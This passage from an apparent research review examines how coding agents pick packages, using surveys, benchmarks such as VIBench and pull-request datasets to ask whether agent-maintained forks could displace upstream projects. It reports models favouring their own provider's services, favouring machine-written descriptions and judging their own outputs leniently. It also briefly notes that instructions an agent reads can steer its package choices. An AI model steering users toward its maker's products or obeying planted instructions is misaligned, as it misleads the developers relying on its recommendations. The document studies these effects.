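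These changes make it more plausible that a fork could displace upstream as an agent's default, but they are weak evidence that a new fork could do so quickly. Amplifying dates Drizzle to 2022, about three years before the training cutoff of Opus 4.6. Drizzle also offered a different design, whereas a fork starts with nearly the same features as upstream, giving a model less reason to prefer it. The projects were also almost empty, and in an established project, existing uses of Prisma would make the agent more likely to choose Prisma.

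The samples are also small. Fable's preference for Drizzle rests on 14 picks. When Ong and Vikati gave the same model the same prompt three times, all three picks agreed in 73% of cases. Rewording a question changed the most common pick about 24% of the time.

Training data alone does not determine which package a model chooses. Amplifying compared the answers of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which both have a training cutoff of January 2026, to 248 shared prompts. The models agreed on whether to write code or use an existing tool 95% of the time, but on the exact tool only 80% of the time. Later stages of training and chance may each explain some of the difference between the models. A developer who switches models could get a different package even if both models were trained on code from the same period.

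Agents from different companies diverge further. In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code the same prompts in 12 categories. Their most common answers matched in seven, and in six of those the answer was to write custom code. Some of the largest gaps involved products owned by the agents' makers. A fork that only one agent favours gains installs only from that agent, so it is less likely to reach a tipping point.

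Amplifying's research directory (2026), last updated in October, lists no rerun of the 20-category survey on a model later than Fable 5. The closest is *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), a July survey that tested two Chinese models and Claude Sonnet 5, mostly on choices of online services. Each pair of models gave the same top pick for 59–63% of the English prompts. Translating a prompt into Chinese changed Claude's top pick in 30% of cases and GLM-5.2's in 61%.

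In that survey's category for code hosting and registries, Sonnet 5 named npmmirror, a Chinese mirror of npm, in 3 of 30 English answers and 4 of 24 Chinese ones. A mirror delivers copies of the same packages, so using it changes who operates the registry but not who maintains the packages. The counts are tiny, but they show that an agent will sometimes recommend a registry other than the usual one.

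### Writing code instead of installing it

An agent can also choose to use no package, which Twist and colleagues' main prompt ruled out. Amplifying found that custom code became more common between Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5. The table shows its share overall and in five of the categories.

| Category | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 categories | 11% | 11.8% | 13.7% | 20.5% | 21.4% |
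| Caching | 0% | 27% | 33% | 46% | 57% |
| Forms and validation | 18% | 15% | 27% | 59% | 48% |
| Email | 32% | 15% | 17% | 32% | 34% |
| Authentication | 52% | 50% | 42% | 50% | 64% |
| Feature flags | 66% | 64% | 78% | 75% | 71% |

The models' choices changed most for caching, which stores results so that a program need not compute or fetch them again. When asked to add caching to the Python project, Sonnet 4.5 proposed Redis, a separate data store. Fable 5 wrote a small cache in the program's own memory, which needed no new dependency. According to its response, this suited a single process, and Redis could replace the cache later. Custom code was already the usual choice for feature flags, which turn parts of a program on or off, and its share rose only slightly.

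How often models write custom code depends heavily on the prompt. Opus 4.6 wrote custom code in 13.7% of picks in this survey, but in 33% of Claude Code's picks in Ong's 12-category comparison. The rise on identical prompts is more informative, though its cause is uncertain. Amplifying tested the older models in February and Opus 4.8 in June, and Claude Code had moved to a newer version by March, so changes to the agent's software may explain part of the increase. Ong and Vikati checked 50 answers labelled as custom code in the February round and judged about 80% of the labels correct.

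The survey may also overstate the trend for ordinary packages. Many of its categories include online services that require an account. In one answer, Fable 5's stated reason for writing its own login system was that only the user could create the account and keys for Supabase, a hosted database service. An agent can install an ordinary package, such as a date parser, without an account.

Writing replacements is feasible for many packages, however. Ding (2026), in *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, describes Python modules that reproduce popular libraries using only the standard library. Ding developed them with help from language models and checked each one against the original library. In several categories the replacements ran 5 to 115 times faster, because the originals carried architectural overhead. They were at a serious disadvantage in image processing and low-level cryptography, where the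 originals rely on compiled C code. Agents that prefer to write their own code should be less likely to replace packages of that kind.

Agents also rewrite existing code without good reason. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, gave agents 75 chains of tasks, averaging five steps each, in existing Python repositories. On average, agents read 84% of the relevant repository code at the first step but only 35% by the fifth. By then, half of the chains contained duplicated logic, although the share of tests passed had barely changed.

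Agents also failed to reuse code that they had found. Every combination of model and agent software read at least 98.9% of the relevant functions that it had written in earlier steps, but reused only 67–86% of them. The experiment concerned functions within a project, not packages. But if agents rewrite functions that they have just read, better search results or package descriptions may not be enough to make them install a package.

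The shift to custom code weakens the first link. Fable 5 picked existing tools about 12% less often than Sonnet 4.5, and 57% less often for caching. If upstream and its fork lose installs in the same proportion, neither gains an advantage over the other. An agent that needs two functions from an abandoned package can write them itself, which removes one reason to publish or adopt a fork. Upstream would still lose users and the rewards they bring, which could hasten the decline that Koren and colleagues describe in human-maintained projects.

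Some of these decisions only postpone an install. In 53 of its 163 pieces of custom code, Fable named a product that could replace the code later, and it named Redis in all 16 hand-written caches. Valkey, a prominent hard fork of Redis since 2024, does not appear in Amplifying's table of the replacements named. This omission may have little effect on actual use, because Valkey uses the same protocol and developers can run it with code written for Redis.

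## Experiments on provider ties, machine authorship and persuasive descriptions

A preference for popular packages mostly protects upstream projects, so agents would need some other reason to choose an agent-maintained fork. They might favour a supplier owned by the model's developer, text written by another model, or a description that closely matches the request. Researchers have found each of these tendencies in some models, but their experiments used cloud services, advertisements and online tools, and none offered a choice between a fork and its upstream project.

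### A model's provider and the services it chooses

A model shows an affiliation preference when it chooses products tied to its own provider more often than unaffiliated models do. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* introduced the benchmark VIBench in May 2026 to measure this preference. Each of its 20 scenarios calls for Python code that uses an outside service, such as file storage, translation or message queues. In every scenario, the model can choose among comparable services from several companies.

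In the direct part of the test, models write code from a single prompt without using tools. Each scenario contains four tasks, and each task comes in three forms: a plain request, a partly written program with gaps, and a request that lists suitable services. Thirteen models completed every form five times, producing 15,600 pieces of code. Ten of the models have ties to Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba or Microsoft, whose services appear in the benchmark. The study pairs Microsoft with OpenAI because the two companies are partners. The other three models, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, have no such ties and serve as controls. The study tested no Anthropic models.

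For each scenario, the study calculates:

preference = (model's rate of choosing its provider's services) − (controls' rate of choosing the same services)

It then averages the results over the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, used Google's services in 47.0% of its direct answers. The controls averaged 28.2%, so Gemini's preference is +18.8 percentage points. Subtracting the controls' rate removes much of the effect of qualities that attract models in general to Google's services, such as popularity or good documentation.

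Seven of the affiliated models and the three controls then worked as agents in OpenCode, an open-source program that lets a model edit files and run commands. Each run produced a ten-file project. Four files matched the direct tasks, two held helper code, and four did unrelated jobs. In the messaging scenario, for instance, one unrelated file translated text and another stored records in a database. With two forms of prompt and five repeats of each scenario, the ten models completed 2,000 runs.

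The table gives each affiliated model's preference in percentage points. Persistence is the provider's share of the unrelated files in runs where the first file used that provider.

| Model | Provider's services | Direct generation | Agent runs | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 | 51.2% |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 | 66.1% |
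| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft/OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Microsoft/OpenAI | +0.5 | +6.9 | 58.8% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 | 77.8% |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 | 14.3% |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | not tested | not tested |

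In direct generation, six of the ten models significantly favoured their own provider. GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus showed no detectable preference, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nova-2 Lite chose their own provider significantly less often than the controls did. Nova-2 Lite used Google's services in 44.7% of its answers and those of Amazon, its own provider, in 11.8%. Models from the same company can have opposite preferences, so affiliation alone is a poor predictor of what a model will choose.

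All seven models tested as agents favoured their own provider, and for six of them the preference was significantly larger than in direct generation. The study does not establish why. Listing the alternatives in the prompt eliminated Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference in direct generation, but in agent runs the preference was still 39 points.

The largest effects look robust. In repeat runs with different agent software, the OpenAI Agents SDK, Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference was 37.2 points and Nova Pro's was 22.9. The smallest effects disappeared, with Granite at +0.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus at −0.9.

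The moderate effects depend partly on which models serve as controls. In agent runs, DeepSeek's model used Microsoft or OpenAI services in 25.2% of the matching files, while Mistral's did so in 14.9%. With DeepSeek's model as the only control, GPT-5.4's preference would shrink from 6.9 points to 1.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference would be nearly 30 points or more against any one of the three controls.

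The persistence figures need more caution because they involve no controls. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 71.4% of the matching files, so it might have used them in most of the unrelated files regardless of what the first file contained. A developer might also stay with one cloud company to avoid managing several accounts. The figures for Qwen 3.6 Plus and Granite come from only nine and seven runs, respectively. Even so, an agent's early choice could make a project harder to move if it leads the project to use one company's services throughout.

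An affiliation preference could help a fork only if the model's provider owned or sponsored it, so it would not help one maintained by an independent developer's agents. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured a fork run by Google as strongly as it favours Google's services in agent runs. Its odds of choosing those services are about five times the controls' odds, which corresponds to b = 5 in the earlier equation. A fork with a 5% share would then gain share if agents chose packages in proportion to their popularity (k = 1), but it would lose share at k = 2, where it needs b above 19.

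### Claude Code, Codex and Bun

Ong's March 2026 comparison for Amplifying tests Codex and Claude Code, the Anthropic agent that VIBench left out. One of the tools it covers is Bun, which runs JavaScript programs and installs packages. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. When asked about JavaScript runtimes and related tools, Claude Code chose Bun in 63% of 30 answers. Codex chose it in 13% of 30 answers and most often recommended the long-established Node.js.

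If all the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval on this 50-point gap would be about ±21 points. But each agent answered each of ten prompts three times, and if the three answers to a prompt always matched, the interval would be about ±37 points. Repeated answers usually matched in Amplifying's February survey, so the true uncertainty is probably closer to ±37 points. Even then, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

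The pattern was similar for feature flags. Codex recommended Statsig, which OpenAI owns, in 27% of 75 answers. Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 28% of its answers but never made it the first choice.

Ownership is only one possible cause, because the agents also differed widely on products that neither company owns. Claude Code chose Twilio for text messages and notifications in 59% of answers, compared with 25% for Codex. Codex chose Cloudflare Workers for running code close to users in 49% of answers, compared with 9% for Claude Code. Ong points out that differences in documentation, training data and familiarity could produce the same gaps.

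The wording of the questions may also have affected the results. One prompt asked whether there was "something faster than what we have", which encourages an agent to suggest a newer runtime. Claude Code recommended Bun, and Codex advised keeping Node.js. An agent inclined to recommend change would choose Bun more often under such a prompt, regardless of who owned Bun.

The comparison also lacks an unaffiliated agent as a control. Running the same prompts on Claude models released before December 2025 would help separate the explanations. If those models already favoured Bun as strongly, Anthropic's purchase could hardly be the cause.

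### Descriptions written by models

A fork could attract agents through its description even if no AI company owned it. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favour items that another model has described. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write alternatives. The same models then chose between the human and machine versions, seeing each pair in both orders.

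Models chose products described by GPT-4 in 89% of cases, while human judges chose them in 36%. For scientific abstracts, the figures were 78% and 61%, and for film summaries, 70% and 58%. The human figures are rough because only 13 research assistants took part, six for each type of text. The gap also depended on which model wrote the text, since models and people chose film summaries by GPT-3.5 about equally often.

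An 89% choice rate means odds of about 8 to 1. If an agent favoured a fork's machine-written description that strongly, the effect could exceed the affiliation preference of Gemini 2.5 Flash. But upstream's maintainers can also use a model to rewrite their description. A fork starts with a copy of upstream's README, so the two may be nearly identical at first. The experiment shows a preference for machine-written prose, and either a human or an agent could maintain the software it describes.

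A model might also favour text from its own family over text from other models. If so, a fork could tailor its documentation to one company's agent. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested for this by reanalysing the choices from the experiment. After adjusting for how appealing each writer's text was to all the models, and for how much each judge favoured machine-written text in general, the average preference for a model's own text was 1.9 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

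All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time. Żatuchin, who runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, concludes that the models share a preference for machine-written text. A well-written machine description might therefore work on agents from several companies, which would affect a fork's total share more than one agent consistently favoring it. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may choose differently.

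The preference can reverse when a label discloses the author. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) paired short passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one story in many styles, with GPT-4's versions of the same exercises. Thirteen models judged which passage in each pair better matched a given style. They chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. The difference between correct and swapped labels was 34.3 percentage points for the models, compared with 13.7 for human participants.

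The same effect appeared, somewhat smaller at 25.8 points, when 14 models judged one another's writing. A fork openly labeled as AI-maintained might lose some of the benefit of a polished machine-written README, although literary style differs greatly from software and an agent can run tests instead of relying on a label. None of these experiments varied who maintained a product, so they can't show whether agents would treat maintenance by AI as an advantage, a drawback or neither.

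### Models as judges of code

Agents may also read a package's source code before choosing it, and they might recognise and favour code like their own. Earlier research found that models acting as judges often rate their own answers above those of other models. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that much of stronger models' self-preference was justified because their answers were better. Models still favoured their own wrong answers, particularly on questions they did poorly on, but reasoning for longer before judging reduced this bias.

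Judges can also appear to favour themselves simply because they have difficulty evaluating hard questions. To correct for this, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge's verdicts on its own answers with its verdicts on another model's answers. After this correction, only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant, but they accounted for 89.6% of the total measured preference, so the examples removed were mostly weak.

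The effect also varies between models. Żatuchin's literature review cites a study in which 20 judges compared answers of equal quality; eight favoured their own work and nine marked it down. According to the review, self-preference also varied between models in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), which tested whether models that screen job applicants favour text like their own.

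Studies of code have found little self-preference. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined older models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Among the five most reliable judges, only GPT-4 overrated its own functions more than other models', and the effect size was negligible.

Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, asked five newer commercial models to identify their own solutions to programming problems. When judging one solution at a time, the models scored between 49% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%. Given a pair, most tended to pick the longer and better-documented solution as their own. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the shortest code of the four models tested most fully, picked out its own solution only about 30% of the time.

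Style also seems to explain the one clear case of self-preference in the study. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured its own solutions, but the preference disappeared when Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments, documentation and type annotations and renamed the variables inside functions. An agent comparing a fork with its upstream might therefore favour whichever has more thorough comments, regardless of who wrote it. The study did not test whether agents prefer machine-written code to human-written code, because models wrote all the solutions.

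Favouritism could also matter inside an agent-maintained project, where one agent may approve another's changes. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found no obvious leniency when a product reviewed its own work. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those from other AI products. Devin and Amazon Q also commented more on their own work, while Codex commented about equally often on both. These averages are only weak evidence of stricter review, because a few pull requests with many comments drove the differences and the self-reviewed changes may have been larger or harder.

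### How descriptions and list order sway the choice

Small changes in how a list is presented can change many of an agent's choices from it. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on ten groups of online tools, such as weather or translation services, with five tools in each group that could do the same job. The models handled 100 requests per group, and each request appeared five times with the list rotated so that every tool came first once.

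The researchers measured how unevenly each model chose among tools by calculating the smallest share of its picks that would have to change for every tool to get 20%. Averages ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Several of the models favoured the same tools, which suggests a common cause. The best predictor of a model's pick was how closely the tool's description matched the request, though this and six other features together explained less than 40% of the variation in picks. Swapping the descriptions of the most-chosen and least-chosen tools moved about 34% of Gemini's picks. Changing only the names had a smaller and less consistent effect.

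A fork's maintainers could therefore gain some installs just by rewriting its registry description to match common requests. This would work only when the agent reads descriptions before choosing, not when it picks a package name it learned in training. The upstream maintainers could also do the same. The uneven choices may be more reasonable than the term "bias" implies, since a model might favour a tool that its training data presented as reliable.

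The order of a list can affect which option a model chooses. In Blankenstein and colleagues' tests, models relied more on position when they had no clear favourite. VIBench found a larger effect in agent runs. Four affiliated models chose their own provider's service 67.3% of the time when it came first in the list of suggestions and 30.2% when it came last. That 37-point difference is close to the largest affiliation preference in the study. When the list omitted the provider, the models chose its service only 0.7% of the time, although the prompt allowed services that were not on the list. In direct generation, position had no consistent effect.

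If package choice works the same way, a registry's search ranking or an employer's approved list could outweigh most preferences built into a model. An operator who controlled such a list could favour forks without first making them more popular. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) shows that instructions an agent reads can steer which packages it chooses.

Blankenstein and colleagues also tested whether training data can create a preference. Studies of software use have not isolated this step in the feedback loop. They further trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 3.5 million tokens (word fragments) of text filled with descriptions of one language-identification service. The model chose that service 0.6% of the time before this training, 12.2% after a third of it, and 12.8% by the end.

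This is direct evidence that exposure can change a model's choices. It also suggests that the gains level off early, since the service never reached the 20% that an even split would have given it. But the training was unusually concentrated. A fork's documentation would be a tiny fraction of a commercial model's training data, and most of the fork's code would look the same as upstream's.

To reduce the bias, Blankenstein and colleagues suggest having a small model identify the tools that can do the job and a program pick one of them at random. The small model they tested almost never included an unsuitable tool, but it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. For packages, this method would remove the popularity feedback but could help forks considerably. If agents decided half of all installs and chose evenly between a fork and its upstream, while people chose the fork 5% of the time, the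 fork's overall share would be 27.5%, even if it offered nothing that upstream lacked. A random choice would also ignore evidence about which project has more testing and more dependable maintainers.

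## What coding agents do in real repositories

Most prompt experiments give a model an empty file or a nearly empty project. Deployed agents often work in projects that already have dependencies, so records of their work are a better guide to how often they choose packages at all. The main public source is AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code opened on GitHub. It holds 932,791 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*), so the agent versions it covers are now more than a year old.

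### How often agents add a package

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* examines 26,760 pull requests written by coding agents in 1,832 repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars. It distinguishes importing a library, which takes a line of code in the file that uses it, from adding a dependency, which takes a new entry in the manifest. It counts only lines that the agents added. Agents imported libraries, including ones that come with the language, in 29.5% of pull requests, but added dependencies in only 1.3%.

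| Language | Pull requests | Import an external library | Add a dependency | Added dependencies that state a version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 7,480 | 38.1% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Python | 7,190 | 26.6% | 2.8% | 82.5% |
| Go | 10,107 | 3.2% | 0.2% | 100% |
| C# | 1,983 | 37.2% | 6.1% | 46.9% |
| All four | 26,760 | 21.8% | 1.3% | 75.0% |

Maintainers merged 57% of the pull requests that added a dependency, compared with 73% overall. About 0.7% of all the pull requests both added a dependency and were merged.

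The study suggests that agents may have avoided new packages because they had trouble installing them. This is more plausible because Codex, whose cloud version works offline by default after setup, opened 87% of the pull requests in the full AIDev dataset. An agent that can't download a package can't test code that uses it. Agents with open access to a registry might add packages more often.

When agents added dependencies, they stated a version 75% of the time. Earlier research on chat models found that about 9% of discussions of libraries mentioned a version, although the two figures aren't directly comparable. A stated version can be as loose as "1.0 or later", and it doesn't restrict who maintains the package.

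The 1.3% figure is probably too low. Singla and colleagues, who also used AIDev, counted about 24,000 additions by agents, whereas the library study found 2,128. They covered seven package ecosystems and about a quarter more pull requests, but that difference seems too small to explain an elevenfold gap.

The format of the manifests may explain some of it. In the main JavaScript and Go manifests, a dependency is often a single line under a heading. A pull request's diff shows only the lines near each edit, so the heading may be out of view. In C# project files and Python's requirements.txt, each line is recognisable as a dependency without a heading. A program that relied on headings to identify dependencies would miss most additions to existing JavaScript and Go manifests, and those languages have the lowest rates in the table. It would still catch manifests that an agent created from scratch,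 and the nine JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests that the study found added more than ten dependencies each on average.

Singla and colleagues checked 100 sets of changes per language by hand, but a sample of that size might contain few dependency additions, so the check may reveal little about how many they missed. Their count could also overstate the number of separate decisions to add a dependency, because one pull request that creates or copies several manifests can contribute dozens of additions. They do not report what share of pull requests added a dependency.

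### Why real projects show more variety

Agents in the library study imported 3,988 distinct external packages, while each model in the main prompt experiment used fewer than 40. The study attributes the difference to the context a project provides and to agents' greater autonomy.

Context could account for most of it. When a repository already uses an unusual library, the agent imports that library again, following a choice a person made earlier. The total also combines five agents, four languages and 1,832 repositories, which works out at about two packages per repository. The prompt experiment tested only Python, and the library study found 948 external packages in 530 Python repositories.

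Use was still concentrated on a few packages. Among pull requests that imported anything external, React appeared in 36% of the TypeScript and JavaScript ones, and the testing tool pytest appeared in 42% of the Python ones. Some imports may not have been choices between suppliers. CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, appeared in 264 Python pull requests, more than twice as many as NumPy. Pull requests to CrewAI's own repository could explain this, since a project's tests normally import the project.

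Added dependencies are better evidence of what agents prefer. The library study found 1,119 distinct packages among its 2,128 additions and concluded that agents don't default to a small set. But much of this variety came from a few pull requests that created whole projects. A new project needs many different packages and lists each one once, so it adds variety even if the agent would choose the same set every time.

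The Python packages that agents added most often were well known. Requests, the standard choice for fetching web pages, came first, appearing in 24 of the 200 Python pull requests that added any package. Two OpenAI packages followed, along with NumPy and pandas. This list is consistent with agents preferring established packages, but it can't show that they chose them more often than people would have for the same tasks.

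### Versions with known vulnerabilities

Singla and colleagues compared the agents' pull requests with 6,618 that people had written in the same 2,807 repositories. For each dependency version that a pull request added or updated to, they checked whether a public database already listed a vulnerability when the pull request was opened. They used their data to argue for DepDec-Bench, a proposed benchmark that would score agents on their dependency decisions as well as on passing tests.

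| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Versions added or updated to | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Already known to be vulnerable | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable choices for which a patched version existed | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable choices that needed a major upgrade to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerabilities fixed minus vulnerabilities introduced | −98 | +1,316 |

Agents chose vulnerable versions about 1.5 times as often as people did. Chance could not plausibly explain the gap if every choice were independent, but dependency changes arrive in batches, so a few large pull requests could have moved either figure considerably. Singla and colleagues also don't know whether agents and people were doing similar tasks. Maintainers may ask people more often than agents to fix vulnerabilities, which would lower the human rate.

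The gap also disappears for critical vulnerabilities. Agents introduced 290 and people introduced 305, or nearly eight per thousand versions in both cases. The extra vulnerabilities that agents introduced were less severe.

When agents chose a vulnerable version, fixing it more often required a major upgrade, which suggests that the version was further out of date. This fits models' tendency to recall old releases. It also makes it less likely that these agents would have found a fork because of its security fixes. In most of the vulnerable cases, upstream had already published a patched version that the agent did not choose.

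### How many projects use agents, and how many choices agents make

An agent can leave traces in a repository through its settings files, its name on a commit (a saved set of changes), or the names and labels of its pull requests. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched for such traces in 128,018 GitHub projects with at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and found them in 22.2% of the projects in February 2026. The paper's higher estimate of 28.7% allows for projects whose developers hide the traces, assuming hidden use is as common there as in projects with visible settings files.

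The team then applied the same method to 12,794 projects created after August 2025. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 72% to 76% of them had adopted coding agents. Requiring each project to have at least 100 commits probably inflates this figure, because a young project reaches that number sooner if agents are doing the work.

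Use of an agent somewhere in a project is weak evidence of who picked its packages, since the agent might have written only one test. Khosravani and Mockus searched more than 180 million repositories and measured agents' share of commits in projects with at least one commit attributed to an agent. That share rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, excluding commits by conventional bots.

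More recently, EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports GitHub's finding that over 40% of September's pull requests began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) reports that only 17.8% of a sample of 1,990 recent public pull requests carried a public mark of an agent. GitHub can use internal records, whereas Amplifying relies on marks that many agents don't leave. Amplifying's data also appear to have faults, such as a drop in pull requests by Google's Jules agent from thousands a week to nine.

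| What researchers counted | Date | Share involving agents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established projects | February 2026 | 22–29% | Robbes and colleagues |
| Established projects, repeat count | April 2026 | 26–33% | Robbes and colleagues |
| Projects created after August 2025 | April 2026 | 72–76% | Robbes and colleagues |
| Commits in projects with any agent commits | March 2026 | 6.7% | Khosravani and Mockus |
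| GitHub pull requests | September 2026 | over 40% | EconoTimes |
| Recent public pull requests | November 2026 | 17.8% | Amplifying |

None of these is the share of installs that agents decide on. In Singla and colleagues' data, agents added or updated about 1.1 dependency versions per pull request and people about 6.1. If agents opened 40% of pull requests and those rates still held, agents would account for roughly 11% of the versions added or updated, or 40% if they now change as many per pull request as people do. The share that agents decide on would be lower in both cases, because people name some of the packages that agents install.

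These figures are below 59%, the level at which the earlier equation first has a tipping point if agents favour a fork by 4 to 1 and respond strongly to popularity (b = 4, k = 2). New projects could already be above that level, since most of them use agents and all their packages still have to be chosen. GitHub's figure more than doubled in six months, so the overall share could also rise quickly.

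Human review might limit agents' influence over packages. Amplifying examined 268 merged agent pull requests in repositories that belonged to organisations or had at least ten stars, and found that a person other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. The developer who started the agent may have checked the rest, but nobody else left a review.

New projects also differ from older ones in the languages they use. Among projects that use agents, Rust appears in 10.5% of new projects and 5.3% of older ones, while Java appears in 0.7% of new projects and 3.1% of older ones. Robbes and colleagues suggest that Rust suits agents because its compiler gives detailed feedback on errors. Rust projects normally get their packages from crates.io and Java projects from Maven Central, so a change of language moves installs to another registry without any fork. The data do not show whether agents or developers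 chose the language, and young projects might have favoured Rust anyway.

### Do agents revive dormant packages?

Snyk's *The 89% Problem* (2026) argues that AI assistants are "quietly resurrecting millions of abandoned open source packages". Snyk sells tools that check packages before an agent installs them. If agents do often choose abandoned packages, they are less tied to popularity than the experiments suggest, and an obscure fork would have a better chance.

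The article classifies 89.5% of packages, about 6.3 million, as dormant. It argues that people look for signs of popularity and maintenance, whereas models draw on all their training data, including abandoned projects. But a package that appears often in that data will still be easier for a model to recall than a rare one. The prompt experiments found that models strongly favoured established names.

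Snyk gives no count of revived packages and only one example, in which a model recommended gorilla/sessions, a once widely used Go library whose repository Snyk describes as archived, meaning closed to further changes. Popular packages that are no longer maintained are natural candidates for a fork, but a model that keeps recommending the original would not help the fork gain users.

No registry appears to have published data that could be used to test Snyk's claim. The closest figures come from Probabl, a company with a commercial interest in scikit-learn, which studied PyPI downloads of 40 popular data-science libraries. Average download growth rose from about 2.4% a month in the 16 months before Claude Code's release to 5.4% in the 16 months after it. The average correlation between week-to-week changes in these downloads and in downloads of AI companies' own Python packages also rose,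 from 0.18 to 0.37.

Probabl's download figures are consistent with agents increasing the use of popular libraries, though automated builds could produce the same pattern. Probabl also selected the libraries with the most downloads, which favours those that had recently grown. The figures include no comparison group of little-used packages, so they can't show whether downloads became more or less concentrated. A direct test would take packages that had gone years without a release and compare how often agents and people add them to new projects.

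### What pull requests leave out

Pull requests capture only part of what agents do, and how much they capture varies by agent. Khosravani and Mockus compared AIDev with their own search of commits over the same months. The search found 7,102 repositories that used Claude Code, 79% of which AIDev would have missed. But it found almost none of the repositories where Codex had opened pull requests, because merging often erases the agent's name from the project's history.

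The kind of work also differs between pull requests and commits. Devin can be traced in both, and new features made up 45% of its classified pull requests but only 21% of its classified commits. Bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. Features are more likely than fixes to need a new package, so rates of adding dependencies in pull requests may not apply to changes that agents commit directly.

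AIDev's studies of dependencies cover repositories with more than 100 stars, so they mostly leave out new projects. An agent that sets up a project may choose a dozen packages before the project has any stars or pull requests. The studies also leave out private company code and packages that an agent installs on a developer's computer for a short script or experiment and never records in a shared manifest. Registries count those downloads, but a download count doesn't show whether a person or an agent chose the package.

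Even in public code, developers can hide an agent's involvement. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) note in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that some agents have a setting that controls whether they sign their commits. Their study of new projects found signs that hidden use is common. The median commit that appeared to be human added 29 lines in the new projects, compared with 10 in older ones, and the researchers think undetected agents are the likely cause. If so, studies are attributing some agents' choices to people, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

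The records are weakest on forks. Robbes and colleagues excluded repositories that GitHub marks as forks from both of their adoption studies, and acknowledge that this can miss a fork that continues after its original becomes inactive. Khosravani and Mockus merged forks with their originals before counting. Both steps prevent copies from inflating the totals, but an agent-maintained fork could have gained many users without appearing separately in either group's data.

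The dependency studies record package names but don't identify which packages are forks. One of the Go packages that agents added most often, gogo/protobuf, began as a fork of Google's library for a widely used data format. It appeared in three of the 16 Go pull requests that added dependencies. The fork long predates coding agents, and agents may not have chosen it deliberately, since Go manifests also list transitive dependencies. To find out how often agents choose forks, researchers would need to trace each added package to its source repository and compare its history with those of older projects.

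## What studies of past forks show about when a fork replaces the original

Before coding agents existed, many forks outlived the projects they came from, but the best-known ones usually did so because the original was already failing. Forks rarely drew most users away from a healthy project, because their maintainers had to keep up with upstream's changes and users had to make the effort to switch.

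### Which project survived

Robles and González-Barahona (2012), in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, found 220 forks of free software by searching the English-language Wikipedia. They counted a project as a fork only if it had a new name, its own infrastructure, such as a website and code repository, and a separate developer community. They classed a project as discontinued if it had shown no activity since mid-2010, about a year before they collected most of the data. The table gives the outcomes they list, which add up to 218 forks.

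| Outcome | Forks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both projects continued | 95 | 44% |
| Only the fork continued, and the original's actual or possible end had prompted it | 44 | 20% |
| Only the fork continued, and something else had prompted it | 21 | 10% |
| Only the original continued | 30 | 14% |
| Neither continued | 19 | 9% |
| The fork merged back into the original | 7 | 3% |
| Other | 2 | 1% |

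In only about 10% of cases (21), a fork outlasted an original that wasn't already failing. The study recorded whether projects were active, not how many people used them, so even these cases don't establish that users moved to the fork.

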